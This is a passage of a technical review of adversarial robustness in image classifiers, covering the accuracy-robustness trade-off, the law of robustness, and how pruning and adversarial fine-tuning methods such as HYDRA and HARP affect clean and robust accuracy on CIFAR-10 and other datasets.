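All these distances are more than twice the budget, so no two of the images compared can be turned into the same picture within that budget. The researchers first had to remove a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

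They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever whole classes, including images outside the dataset, lie at least 2r apart and attacks move an image by no more than r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If CIFAR-10's classes were 0.212 apart, an attacked cat image would be at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier would still label it correctly.

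The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that its condition holds. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 requires two images to differ by that much in only one of their 3,072 values. The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the same test, even though the loss of accuracy is unavoidable on that data. Among 60,000 examples with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, because chance alone produces a large difference somewhere among 10,000 noisy features. That is over 60 times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change each feature.

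Yang and colleagues correctly object that the classes in the Tsipras model overlap, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. However, measuring distances in a finite sample can't reveal that overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about new images also assumes that the sampled images represent the full classes.

There is direct evidence against perfect separation. Some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid looked like another class, although each was within 8/255 of a correctly labelled photograph. Such overlap mainly limits robust accuracy. It would also limit clean accuracy only if natural photographs of the other class often fell in the same regions of image space.

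Human vision is a different kind of evidence that robust and accurate classifiers exist. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that imperceptible changes do not affect a human classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore suggests that a good robust classifier is possible, but not necessarily one with 99.5% clean accuracy.

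Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a more encouraging result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, for two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. Under mild conditions on the data, the boundary of the most robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to the perturbation budget ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. A very small budget therefore doesn't require a large change in the ideal classifier.

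Their guarantee for finite data is much less useful for images because it requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of input values and C is at least 1.5. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that number has almost 7,000 digits even with C = 1.5. The theorem also assumes complete flexibility, which pruning reduces. In a related result, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that even well-separated classes can require enormous networks.

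### How much of the loss comes from limited data?

An adversarially trained network loses almost no accuracy on the images it trained on. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 99.84% clean accuracy on the training images and about 93% under PGD. On test images, the same network scored 83.51% clean and 43.51% under PGD. A normally trained network scored 100% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks was 0.16 points on training images and 10.3 points on test images. The robust network may have memorised its training images, but it did fit them, so its lower test accuracy is a failure to generalise.

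Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adversarial training could worsen generalisation even when every altered example has the correct label. Their simplest illustration uses a model with three weights, which predicts y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the inputs have mean zero, with variance 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), for which y = 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). They are wrong only about θ₁, and the average squared error is 1.
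2. A second, correct example is (1, 1, 0), for which y = 1 again. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The average squared error is now 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.
3. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero.

The second example makes the model worse because it doesn't show whether x₁ or x₂ accounts for the output. The model attributes the output equally to both, and a mistake about x₂ causes larger errors because x₂ varies more. Similarly, altered images could teach a network something true about the neighbourhood of each training image but make its answers less accurate elsewhere.

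If this explanation is right, the loss should shrink as the amount of data grows, and the researchers found this trend when they varied the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data was scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when data was plentiful. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also argues that extra data can widen the gap between robust and normal models.

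Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero if the perturbation budget is small, but never disappears if the budget is large enough to change the true answer. The recent results with millions of generated images are consistent with the shrinking phase, at least for CIFAR-10.

Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, which trains a network normally, uses it to label the unlabelled images, and then trains a robust network on both these and the original images. This keeps the robust network's predictions close to the normal network's on realistic images.

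In the three-weight example, the equivalent step is to choose, from all weights that fit the first two examples, those whose predictions on typical inputs stay closest to the original model's. This gives the weights (10/11, 1/11, 1) and reduces the error from 2.75 to 0.09. The researchers proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, a model trained this way never has a larger clean error than the normal model, and its robust error equals its clean error.

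The gain is smaller in real networks. The researchers trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Normal self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Unusually, this table includes a normal network trained with the same extra images, a baseline that is missing for the best recent models. The robust network's clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower than this baseline's, compared with 7.9 points lower when neither network has extra images. The half a million extra images therefore removed about two-fifths of the gap.

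When the allowed perturbations were small, robust self-training had a lower clean error than normal training. But normal training used only the labelled images, so this comparison doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy.

The labels on the extra images don't have to be very accurate. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), robust self-training with only 8,000 true labels roughly matched the robust accuracy of the best fully supervised method of the time.

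Robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network against rotations and shifts, its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. A slightly rotated cat is still a cat, and a network benefits from learning this. Resistance to arbitrary changes in every pixel seems harder to learn from the same number of images.

### Changing the definition of robust error

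*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the drop in accuracy to the objective used in adversarial training. Suppose an image has a true 90% probability of showing a horse, and a slightly altered version has a true probability of 60%. The usual robust loss trains the network to predict 90% for both. A network that predicted the true probabilities would not minimise this loss, so training pushes it towards predictions that differ too little between similar images.

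Their alternative, called SCORE, compares the network's answer on each altered image with the true probability for that altered image. The true probabilities are then the best possible answer for both clean and robust performance. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so the researchers used an approximation that kept the usual target but replaced the standard measure of difference between probabilities with the squared difference.

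With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this change and a limit on extreme losses raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

The clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images rose more, from 85.97% to 88.61%, with about the same robustness. Most of this gain probably came from a lower β. In a separate comparison using the new loss, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, again with almost no change in robust accuracy. With a large network and more data, a high β can therefore reduce clean accuracy with little or no gain in robustness.

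Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class never changes within the budget, so their definition gives the usual robust accuracy when applied to final answers and doesn't make the test easier. That assumption alone removes the conflict in theory, because the most accurate classifier is then robust too. The assumption is false in the Tsipras model, where reversing the weak features changes the most likely label. Pang and colleagues also say that a trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

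Other redefinitions do change the test. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier's answer to stay the same around an input only as far as the ideal classifier's answer does. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also adapts the protected region to each input, so that robustness never conflicts with the best possible accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a looser standard that allows a small share of wrong answers near each input.

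These definitions may describe what users want better than a single budget for all images does, and they give some support to training with separate budgets. But a method that loses no accuracy under them could still fail against an attacker with the full 8/255, which is the test that matters here.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that robustness and clean accuracy don't conflict if some ideally accurate classifier keeps its decision boundary further from the data than the fixed perturbation budget. If the budget exceeds that margin, adversarial training can lose clean accuracy. Nobody knows how large the margin is for photographs.

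### What pruning and fine-tuning could recover

On CIFAR-10, the robust transformer of Huang and colleagues has about 4.4 points less clean accuracy than the best normal model. The unavoidable loss on this dataset is therefore at most about 4.4 points for networks that are equally or less robust. Whatever its exact size, pruning and fine-tuning can't recover it without giving up robustness.

Data and training account for more of the loss in ordinary robust networks. Generated images and longer training recovered about 8 of the 11.5 points lost by the WideResNet-28-10, so that part of the loss was avoidable. Pruning might recover some of the same points by acting as regularisation.

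Experiments with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, give a rough idea of how much regularisation can help. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, dropout reduced one robust method's loss of clean accuracy on SVHN from 3.5 to 1.5 percentage points, relative to normal networks trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the loss from ordinary adversarial training only from 10.3 to 8.7 points, and robust accuracy fell slightly.

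It is clearer in theory how fine-tuning could raise clean accuracy. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of classifiers that are all optimally robust but differ in clean accuracy. If equally robust trained networks can also differ in this way, fine-tuning could raise a network's clean accuracy without making it less robust. Robust self-training suggests that fine-tuning could do this by keeping the network's predictions on clean images close to those of a normally trained network.

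Pruning and fine-tuning add no new images, however. If accuracy falls mainly because 50,000 photographs contain too little information, these methods can only make better use of the information available. Pruning could also lower accuracy further by removing flexibility that the network needs to form a robust decision boundary.

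## Does pruning alone make a network more robust?

Pruning a network trained without adversarial examples sometimes makes it harder to fool with very small changes to a picture. This benefit almost disappears when the changes can be as large as the standard budget of 8/255, and heavy pruning usually makes networks easier to fool. Theorists have argued both that pruning helps robustness and that it hurts. These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because the first kind sets an upper limit on how sensitive a sparse network can be and the second sets a lower limit.

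### How removing weights could help

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, made the best-known case for pruning. They start from a guarantee that holds for any classifier that scores each class and picks the highest score. No attack smaller than this radius can change its answer:

radius = margin / L

The margin is the winning class's lead over a rival class, and L is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which that lead can change near the picture. If the lead is 2 and L is 40, an attacker must change the picture by at least 2/40 = 0.05. With several rival classes, the lower bound is the smallest of their ratios.

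For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, L is the sum of the absolute weights. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* that the guarantee holds in this form when a linear classifier takes a sparse summary of the picture as its input. For the five weights used earlier to illustrate pruning (0.80, −0.05, 0.31, −0.62 and 0.02), removing the two smallest in magnitude lowers L from 1.80 to 1.73.

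| Input | Margin before | Radius before | Margin after | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.403 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.242 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.152 | 0.088 |

Pruning lowers L by the same 4% for both inputs. The first input also gains some margin, so its radius grows. The second loses 12% of its margin, so its radius shrinks.

In a deep network, L is at most the product of terms that measure the size of each layer's weights. Guo and colleagues analyze random pruning, which deletes each weight independently with a probability fixed for its layer. They prove an upper bound on the average L that falls as the deletion probability in any layer rises. They conclude that moderate sparsity should make an oversized network more robust.

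### From the bound to a real pruned network

The theorem is weaker support for pruning than it looks, because lowering an upper bound on L doesn't necessarily lower L, and the bound barely changes for networks of realistic size. In the proof, the reduction comes from the chance that random deletion switches off every unit in the last hidden layer, leaving a network that gives the same answer for every image. Suppose that layer has 100 units with 50 active inputs each, and that 90% of the weights are removed. The probability that one unit loses all its active inputs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The probability that all 100 units do is about 1 in 10²²⁹.

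Pruning isn't random in practice either, since magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which contribute most to L. In the five-weight example, removing 40% of the weights by magnitude reduces the weight vector's Euclidean length by only 0.1%, compared with about 23% for random removal.

The bound also leaves out the margin. Halving all of a network's scores halves both L and every margin, so the radius stays the same. Randomly deleting weights has a similar effect on a linear classifier. Deleting 40% of them cuts both the average margin and the sum of absolute weights by 40%, so the ℓ∞ radius hardly changes. The Euclidean length of the weight vector falls by only about 23%, so the ℓ2 radius shrinks by roughly a quarter.

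Fine-tuning changes the weights that remain after pruning. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that pruning alone improves a certified bound for simulated robot controllers, but notes that later training can enlarge the weights and undo some of the improvement.

### What Guo and colleagues measured

Guo and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their theorem. They trained networks normally on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights by magnitude and retrained. They attacked the networks with FGSM and a randomised version of it, and with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which both search for the smallest change to the input, measured in ℓ2 distance, that changes the network's answer.

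For linear classifiers, sparsity improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks. In the task of telling ones from sevens, the average change DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001. For deep networks, robustness to both kinds of attack rose with sparsity up to some threshold and then fell sharply. This fall could begin before clean accuracy dropped, so checking clean accuracy alone would miss it.

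Two very sparse MNIST networks, which they took from earlier work, show what lies beyond the threshold.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average change DeepFool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 looks much more robust under FGSM but clearly less robust under DeepFool. Testing with a single weak attack can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion even about whether pruning helps or hurts robustness. Guo and colleagues did not test any network with PGD.

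### Why robustness may need more weights

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric argument for the opposite view. A normal classifier has to separate individual pictures, whereas a robust one has to separate boxes, each containing every permitted altered version of a picture. A straight line that separates the pictures may cut through the boxes. A robust boundary therefore usually has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

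They tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Under PGD training, the small networks ended up predicting one class for every picture, although normal training could make the same networks accurate. The loss on attacked pictures fell steadily as the networks grew. Larger networks also withstood one-step attacks better when trained normally, especially attacks with small perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Guo and colleagues that removing weights helps against one-step attacks.

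Other researchers dispute that capacity is what matters. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues that surplus capacity is a liability, partly on the grounds that the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues leave some of their capacity unused. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that larger networks are better at resisting attacks transferred from other networks but more vulnerable to the C&W attack.

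The geometric argument applies mainly to networks that have learned a robust boundary. A normally trained network has no such boundary to lose, so the argument gives little reason to expect pruning to harm it. The argument matters much more when a network is adversarially trained.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the idea about capacity into a theorem. Fitting n training examples generally takes about n adjustable weights. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that stays small, takes about n × d weights, where d is the number of input values. With p weights, and up to logarithmic factors, the law is:

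L ≥ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here L is the largest rate of change anywhere in the input space, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and g is how far the network's training error is below that noise level. A network can get below that level only by partly memorising the noise.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. In many high-dimensional datasets, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call this property isoperimetry. One fixed smooth function therefore has only a tiny chance of matching n random labels, roughly e^(−nd/L²).
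2. A family of networks with p weights contains about eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
3. For at least one of them to match the labels, p must be about nd/L² or more. Rearranging gives the law.

Pruning changes only the second step. If s of the p weights remain, there are at most pˢ ways to choose them and about eˢ settings for each choice. The count now depends mostly on s, so s replaces p in the law, apart from a logarithmic factor. Starting from a huge dense network therefore barely weakens the law's limit on a pruned one. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid the law either.

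Pruning weights raises the minimum value of L. Removing half of them multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41, and removing 90% multiplies it by about 3.16.

### What the law leaves open

Pruning could lower a dense network's L even while raising the minimum possible L, because the network's L can start far above that minimum. The upper bound from Guo and colleagues and the lower bound from Bubeck and Sellke can therefore both be right, and a real network's sensitivity can move either way between them. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee robustness, since large networks can still lack it after normal training.

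The law also concerns the steepest point anywhere in the input space, but the guaranteed radius depends on the slope near a particular picture. A network could be steep only where no photographs lie. The law applies only when a network fits its training labels better than the noise should allow, so stopping training early could avoid it.

The amount of pruning the law permits is hard to work out because the right value of d is uncertain. If d is the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, and removing half of the WideResNet-70-16's 267 million weights would take it slightly below that. But photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to depend on this smaller effective dimension. If it were 30 for CIFAR-10 (an invented figure), nd would be only 1.5 million, and almost any amount of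 pruning would leave a large network above that.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but stressed that the comparison was speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires between 1 and 10 million weights. Bubeck and Sellke also suggested that robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion weights, far more than the models of the time had. That estimate is very uncertain. They also cited an effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce nd to about 560 million, within the range of networks that already existed.

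The original theorem is for ℓ2 changes and mainly for squared error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists extensions to common classification losses and to data without isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same lower bound for data with heavier tails, under an extra condition on capacity. These extensions don't show how close a trained network is to its limit.

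### Which weights remain also matters

L depends on how evenly a layer spreads its strength across directions, as well as on how many weights remain. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* examines this effect. For example, one layer might stretch changes by a factor of 1 in each of two directions, while another stretches them by 1.4 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. The layers are equally large when measured by the sum of their squared factors, which is 2 for both. But an attacker who finds the second layer's strong direction gets 40% more effect from a perturbation of the same size.

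Networks that are easy to prune by whole filters, or to compress into fewer dimensions, tend to resemble the second layer. The researchers trained networks normally on CIFAR-10 while pushing them towards this structure, then attacked them at 2/255 with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Even before any pruning, robust accuracy fell as the push became stronger, both in simple fully connected networks and in a ResNet-18.

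This is consistent with some reports of a benefit from sparsity. In these experiments, the researchers kept the overall size of the weights from shrinking to isolate the effect of concentration. When they let it shrink, the two effects opposed each other, and concentration outweighed shrinkage only as the push towards sparsity grew stronger. That fits a pattern in which mild pruning helps a little and heavy pruning hurts. But the main results are for whole filters and for directions, and may not apply fully to pruning individual weights.

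### Small gains under weak attacks

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed the conflicting experiments. The first, an unpublished 2018 study by Luyu Wang and colleagues, found that pruned networks kept their accuracy but did worse than dense ones under FGSM attacks, and that neither kind withstood PGD attacks. The two studies of pruning alone that reported a benefit, one of them by Guo and colleagues, both retrained the networks after pruning, and neither used PGD.

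In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed whole filters or layers from CIFAR-10 networks, then fine-tuned the networks on clean images. After a ResNet56 lost 10% of its filters, its accuracy under an FGSM attack at 8/255 rose from 21.6% to 25.3%, and its clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. A MobileNetV2 gained 0.6 points under the same attack, but a VGG16 lost 2.2.

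ResNet56 gained between 3.0 and 4.3 points under five different rules for choosing filters. The gain depended more on how the researchers trained the pruned network. Training it from scratch for the usual time gave a gain of 3.6 points, but doubling the training time cut the gain to 1.6. The gain is therefore not much larger than the variation between training set-ups. FGSM is also a weak attack. Most of the 25.3% would probably disappear under PGD at the same budget, and the difference between the two networks could disappear too.

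Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a better test. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and pruned a normally trained ResNet-18 in steps, halving the number of weights each time and fine-tuning on clean images. Their PGD attack took 40 steps, but its largest perturbation budget was only 1/255.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.25/255 | PGD at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
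|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 55.2% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 69.5% | 56.3% | 34.7% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 62.7% | 42.8% | 15.8% |

At 50% sparsity, every result in the table improves a little. The largest gain, 3 points, is only about eight images, because the researchers tested this network on just 256. They did, however, average the results of five training runs. The harm from heavy pruning is much clearer. At 93.75% sparsity, the network loses more than half its robust accuracy at 1/255, while its clean accuracy is still higher than the dense network's.

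Results varied more under other attacks. At 50% sparsity, accuracy rose by up to 3.4 points under attacks that change a limited number of pixels. Under the C&W attack, it fell slightly at three of the four budgets and rose by 2.7 points at the largest. Merkle and colleagues suggest that mild pruning removes parts of the network that respond to unusual inputs, but they didn't test this explanation.

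### A large gain that shrinks with the budget

The biggest reported improvement comes from *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026), which aims to make networks work on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as cartoons when the training pictures were photographs and sketches. The method freezes the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and learns which ones to remove, favouring those that training on different styles would push in opposite directions. It needs no fine-tuning afterwards.

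They then attacked the dense network and a version with 80% of the weights removed, using 5 PGD steps for the smallest budgets and 10 for the rest. On the PACS dataset, which has four styles, the results were:

| Budget | Dense, familiar styles | 80% sparse, familiar styles | Dense, new style | 80% sparse, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
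| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

A gain of 34 points at 2/255 is too large to be sampling error. At 8/255 the gain is 7 points on familiar styles, and there is no gain on the new one. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, the sparse network gained 15 points on familiar styles at 2/255 and 1.6 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the dense network's.

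Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Learning which weights to remove is a kind of training that the dense network didn't receive. The choice of weights matters a great deal, since ordinary magnitude pruning to 80%, without fine-tuning, cut clean accuracy on new PACS styles from 84.4% to 46.9%. Sazdar and colleagues hypothesize that weights sensitive to style may also be the ones that attackers exploit. Testing with a longer attack, or one that doesn't use gradients, would show how much of the gain at 2/255 is real.

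### Robustness at the standard budget

None of the experiments by Guo, Jordao, Merkle or Sazdar and their colleagues used AutoAttack, so they don't show how robust a pruned normal network is by the field's usual standard. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is probably close to 0%. Dense normal networks score 0% on that test. The best PGD result for a pruned one at the same budget is 12.4%, but that attack ran for only ten steps, and AutoAttack would very probably lower the figure. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps about 49% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

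Pruning alone therefore preserves clean accuracy but does not make the network robust. When Merkle and colleagues removed half the weights from a ResNet-18, it became slightly more accurate than the dense original. This makes mild pruning a promising starting point, but almost all the robustness would still have to come from adversarial training, which they left out of their experiments because it lowers clean accuracy. They proposed adding a moderate amount of it to mild pruning and fine-tuning, and described the "holy grail" of the field as a large gain in robustness with no loss of clean accuracy relative to the standard baseline.

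## What happens when pruning, adversarial training and fine-tuning are combined?

An adversarially trained network can have 90% of its weights pruned and still match its original clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, these pruned networks remain about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on clean images than normally trained ones. Pruning and fine-tuning can therefore avoid adding to the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but they recover very little of it. Most of the experiments remove at least 80% of the weights and train at the full perturbation limit of 8/255, so they are weak evidence about milder pruning and adversarial training.

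### The three-stage method

Most methods train a network adversarially, prune it, then fine-tune it adversarially. Fine-tuning is essential if a simple rule chooses which weights to remove. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed filters from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. Almost every network fell to 10% accuracy without fine-tuning, no better than guessing among ten classes. After fine-tuning, a full-width network that had lost half its filters reached 80.8% clean accuracy and 46.4% robust accuracy under PGD, both within three points of the dense network's.

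### How the methods choose which weights to remove

Ye and colleagues got better results by preparing the network for pruning before removing anything. Their method, ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), keeps a sparse copy z of the weights θ and gradually draws the two together. A third set of numbers, u, keeps a running total of the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

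1. Update θ by adversarial training, with an extra penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ sets its strength.
2. Set z to θ + u, but with all except the largest entries replaced by zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

For the five weights used earlier (0.80, −0.05, 0.31, −0.62 and 0.02), 40% sparsity gives z = (0.80, 0, 0.31, −0.62, 0). If u starts at zero, it becomes (0, −0.05, 0, 0, 0.02). In the next round, the penalty pulls the second weight past zero towards +0.05, and the pull strengthens as long as the weight stays negative. A weight that matters for resisting attacks can still grow and replace one of the three kept so far. By the end, the weights due for removal are close to zero, so deleting them does little damage.

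ADMM helped most when pruning was severe. Compared with simply pruning and retraining, it raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point when Ye and colleagues halved the width of ResNet-18 and by 3.9 points when they cut it to a sixteenth.

ADMM still removes the smallest weights, but a small weight may matter for robustness. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead learns which weights to keep. It freezes the trained weights and gives each one an importance score. At every step, it keeps only the weights with the largest scores, attacks the pruned network, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss on the attacked images.

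A weight is either kept or removed, so a small change in its score usually has no effect, and the true gradient is usually zero. HYDRA therefore calculates the update as if the mask changed smoothly with the scores. This allows a removed weight's score to rise enough for the weight to be restored. HYDRA fixes the mask after 20 epochs, then does 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning.

Accuracy depends heavily on the starting scores. At 90% sparsity, a VGG-16 (an older and simpler design than ResNet-18) reached 80.5% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy when its scores started proportional to the weights. With random starting scores, it reached only about 75% and 45%, roughly the same as a sparse network trained from scratch.

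HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, although some layers can spare far more than others. HARP, the method that Zhao and Wressnegger (2023), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduced, learns a separate share for each layer along with the scores. It adds this penalty to the robust loss:

max(weights kept / weights allowed − 1, 0)

If the target is to keep 1% of the weights and the network still has 10%, the penalty is 10 − 1 = 9. It falls to zero once the network reaches the target. HARP gives the penalty little influence at first and more later, so the early steps mainly favour robustness.

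Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts separately and together on a ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed. Learning only the scores gave 72.1% clean accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy under PGD, while learning only the layer shares gave 76.4% and 46.6%. Learning both gave 80.3% and 50.4%. Setting HYDRA's layer shares with a fixed formula called LAMP took much less computation and worked almost as well, giving 80.2% and 50.1%. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, however, LAMP lowered HYDRA's clean accuracy from 49.1% to 44.4%.

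*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness shared by HYDRA and HARP. If two weights score 0.301 and 0.299 and the cut-off lies between them, a tiny change in the scores can swap which one survives. At each step, S2AP estimates which small change to the scores would most increase the loss on attacked images. It applies that change temporarily, calculates the score update, then undoes the change. This favours masks that do not depend on tiny differences in score.

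S2AP extends existing methods and perturbs the remaining weights in the same way during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of HARP and HYDRA by up to 1.3 points. For a ResNet-18, it lengthened the pruning stage from 3.3 to 4.0 hours.

### Accuracy before and after pruning

For each paper, the table shows CIFAR-10 results at the lowest sparsity where the paper reports both a dense robust network and a pruned, fine-tuned one. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255.

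| Method and network | Removed | Attack | Dense robust network | Pruned and fine-tuned | Clean accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | Half the filters | PGD | 82.7% / 49.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% | 94.8% |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 90% of weights | PGD | 82.7% / 51.9% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 95.0% |
| HARP, ResNet-18 | 90% of weights | PGD | 84.2% / 53.3% | 84.8% / 53.5% | 95.1% |
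| HARP with S2AP, ResNet-18 | 80% of weights | AutoAttack | 81.6% / 49.4% | 81.4% / 50.1% | 94.9% |

HARP matches the dense robust network on both measures, with or without S2AP. ADMM comes close, and HYDRA falls more than two points short on both. ADMM's figures may be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose which training checkpoint to report.

The pruned networks are all less accurate on clean data than the standard baseline, by 10.4 points (HARP) to 14.5 points (HYDRA). They are about 15 to 19 points below the best normally trained model of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

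Pruning does not cause this shortfall. When Zhao and Wressnegger used HARP to remove 90% of the weights from a normally trained ResNet-18, its clean accuracy went from 95.1% to 95.3%. The normally trained network in the last row of the table is also pruned to 80% sparsity, yet it is 13.5 points more accurate on clean images than the robust network. The main difference between the two is that the normally trained network never trained on attacked images.

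Combining the three methods recovers at most about a twentieth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. In HARP, the dense robust network's clean accuracy was 10.9 points below the standard baseline, and pruning and fine-tuning recovered 0.5 points. At 90% sparsity, S2AP reached 82.1% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 0.5 points higher than the dense robust network's, which was more than 13 points below the standard baseline.

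### Easier and harder datasets

On MNIST, almost no clean accuracy is lost. Ye and colleagues halved the number of filters in an adversarially trained network and reached 99.0% clean accuracy, 0.3 points below the standard baseline. That gap is about 30 of the 10,000 test images, which is small but probably more than chance. The dense robust network also reached 99.0%, so pruning did not narrow the gap. Robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 rose from 94.7% to 95.4%.

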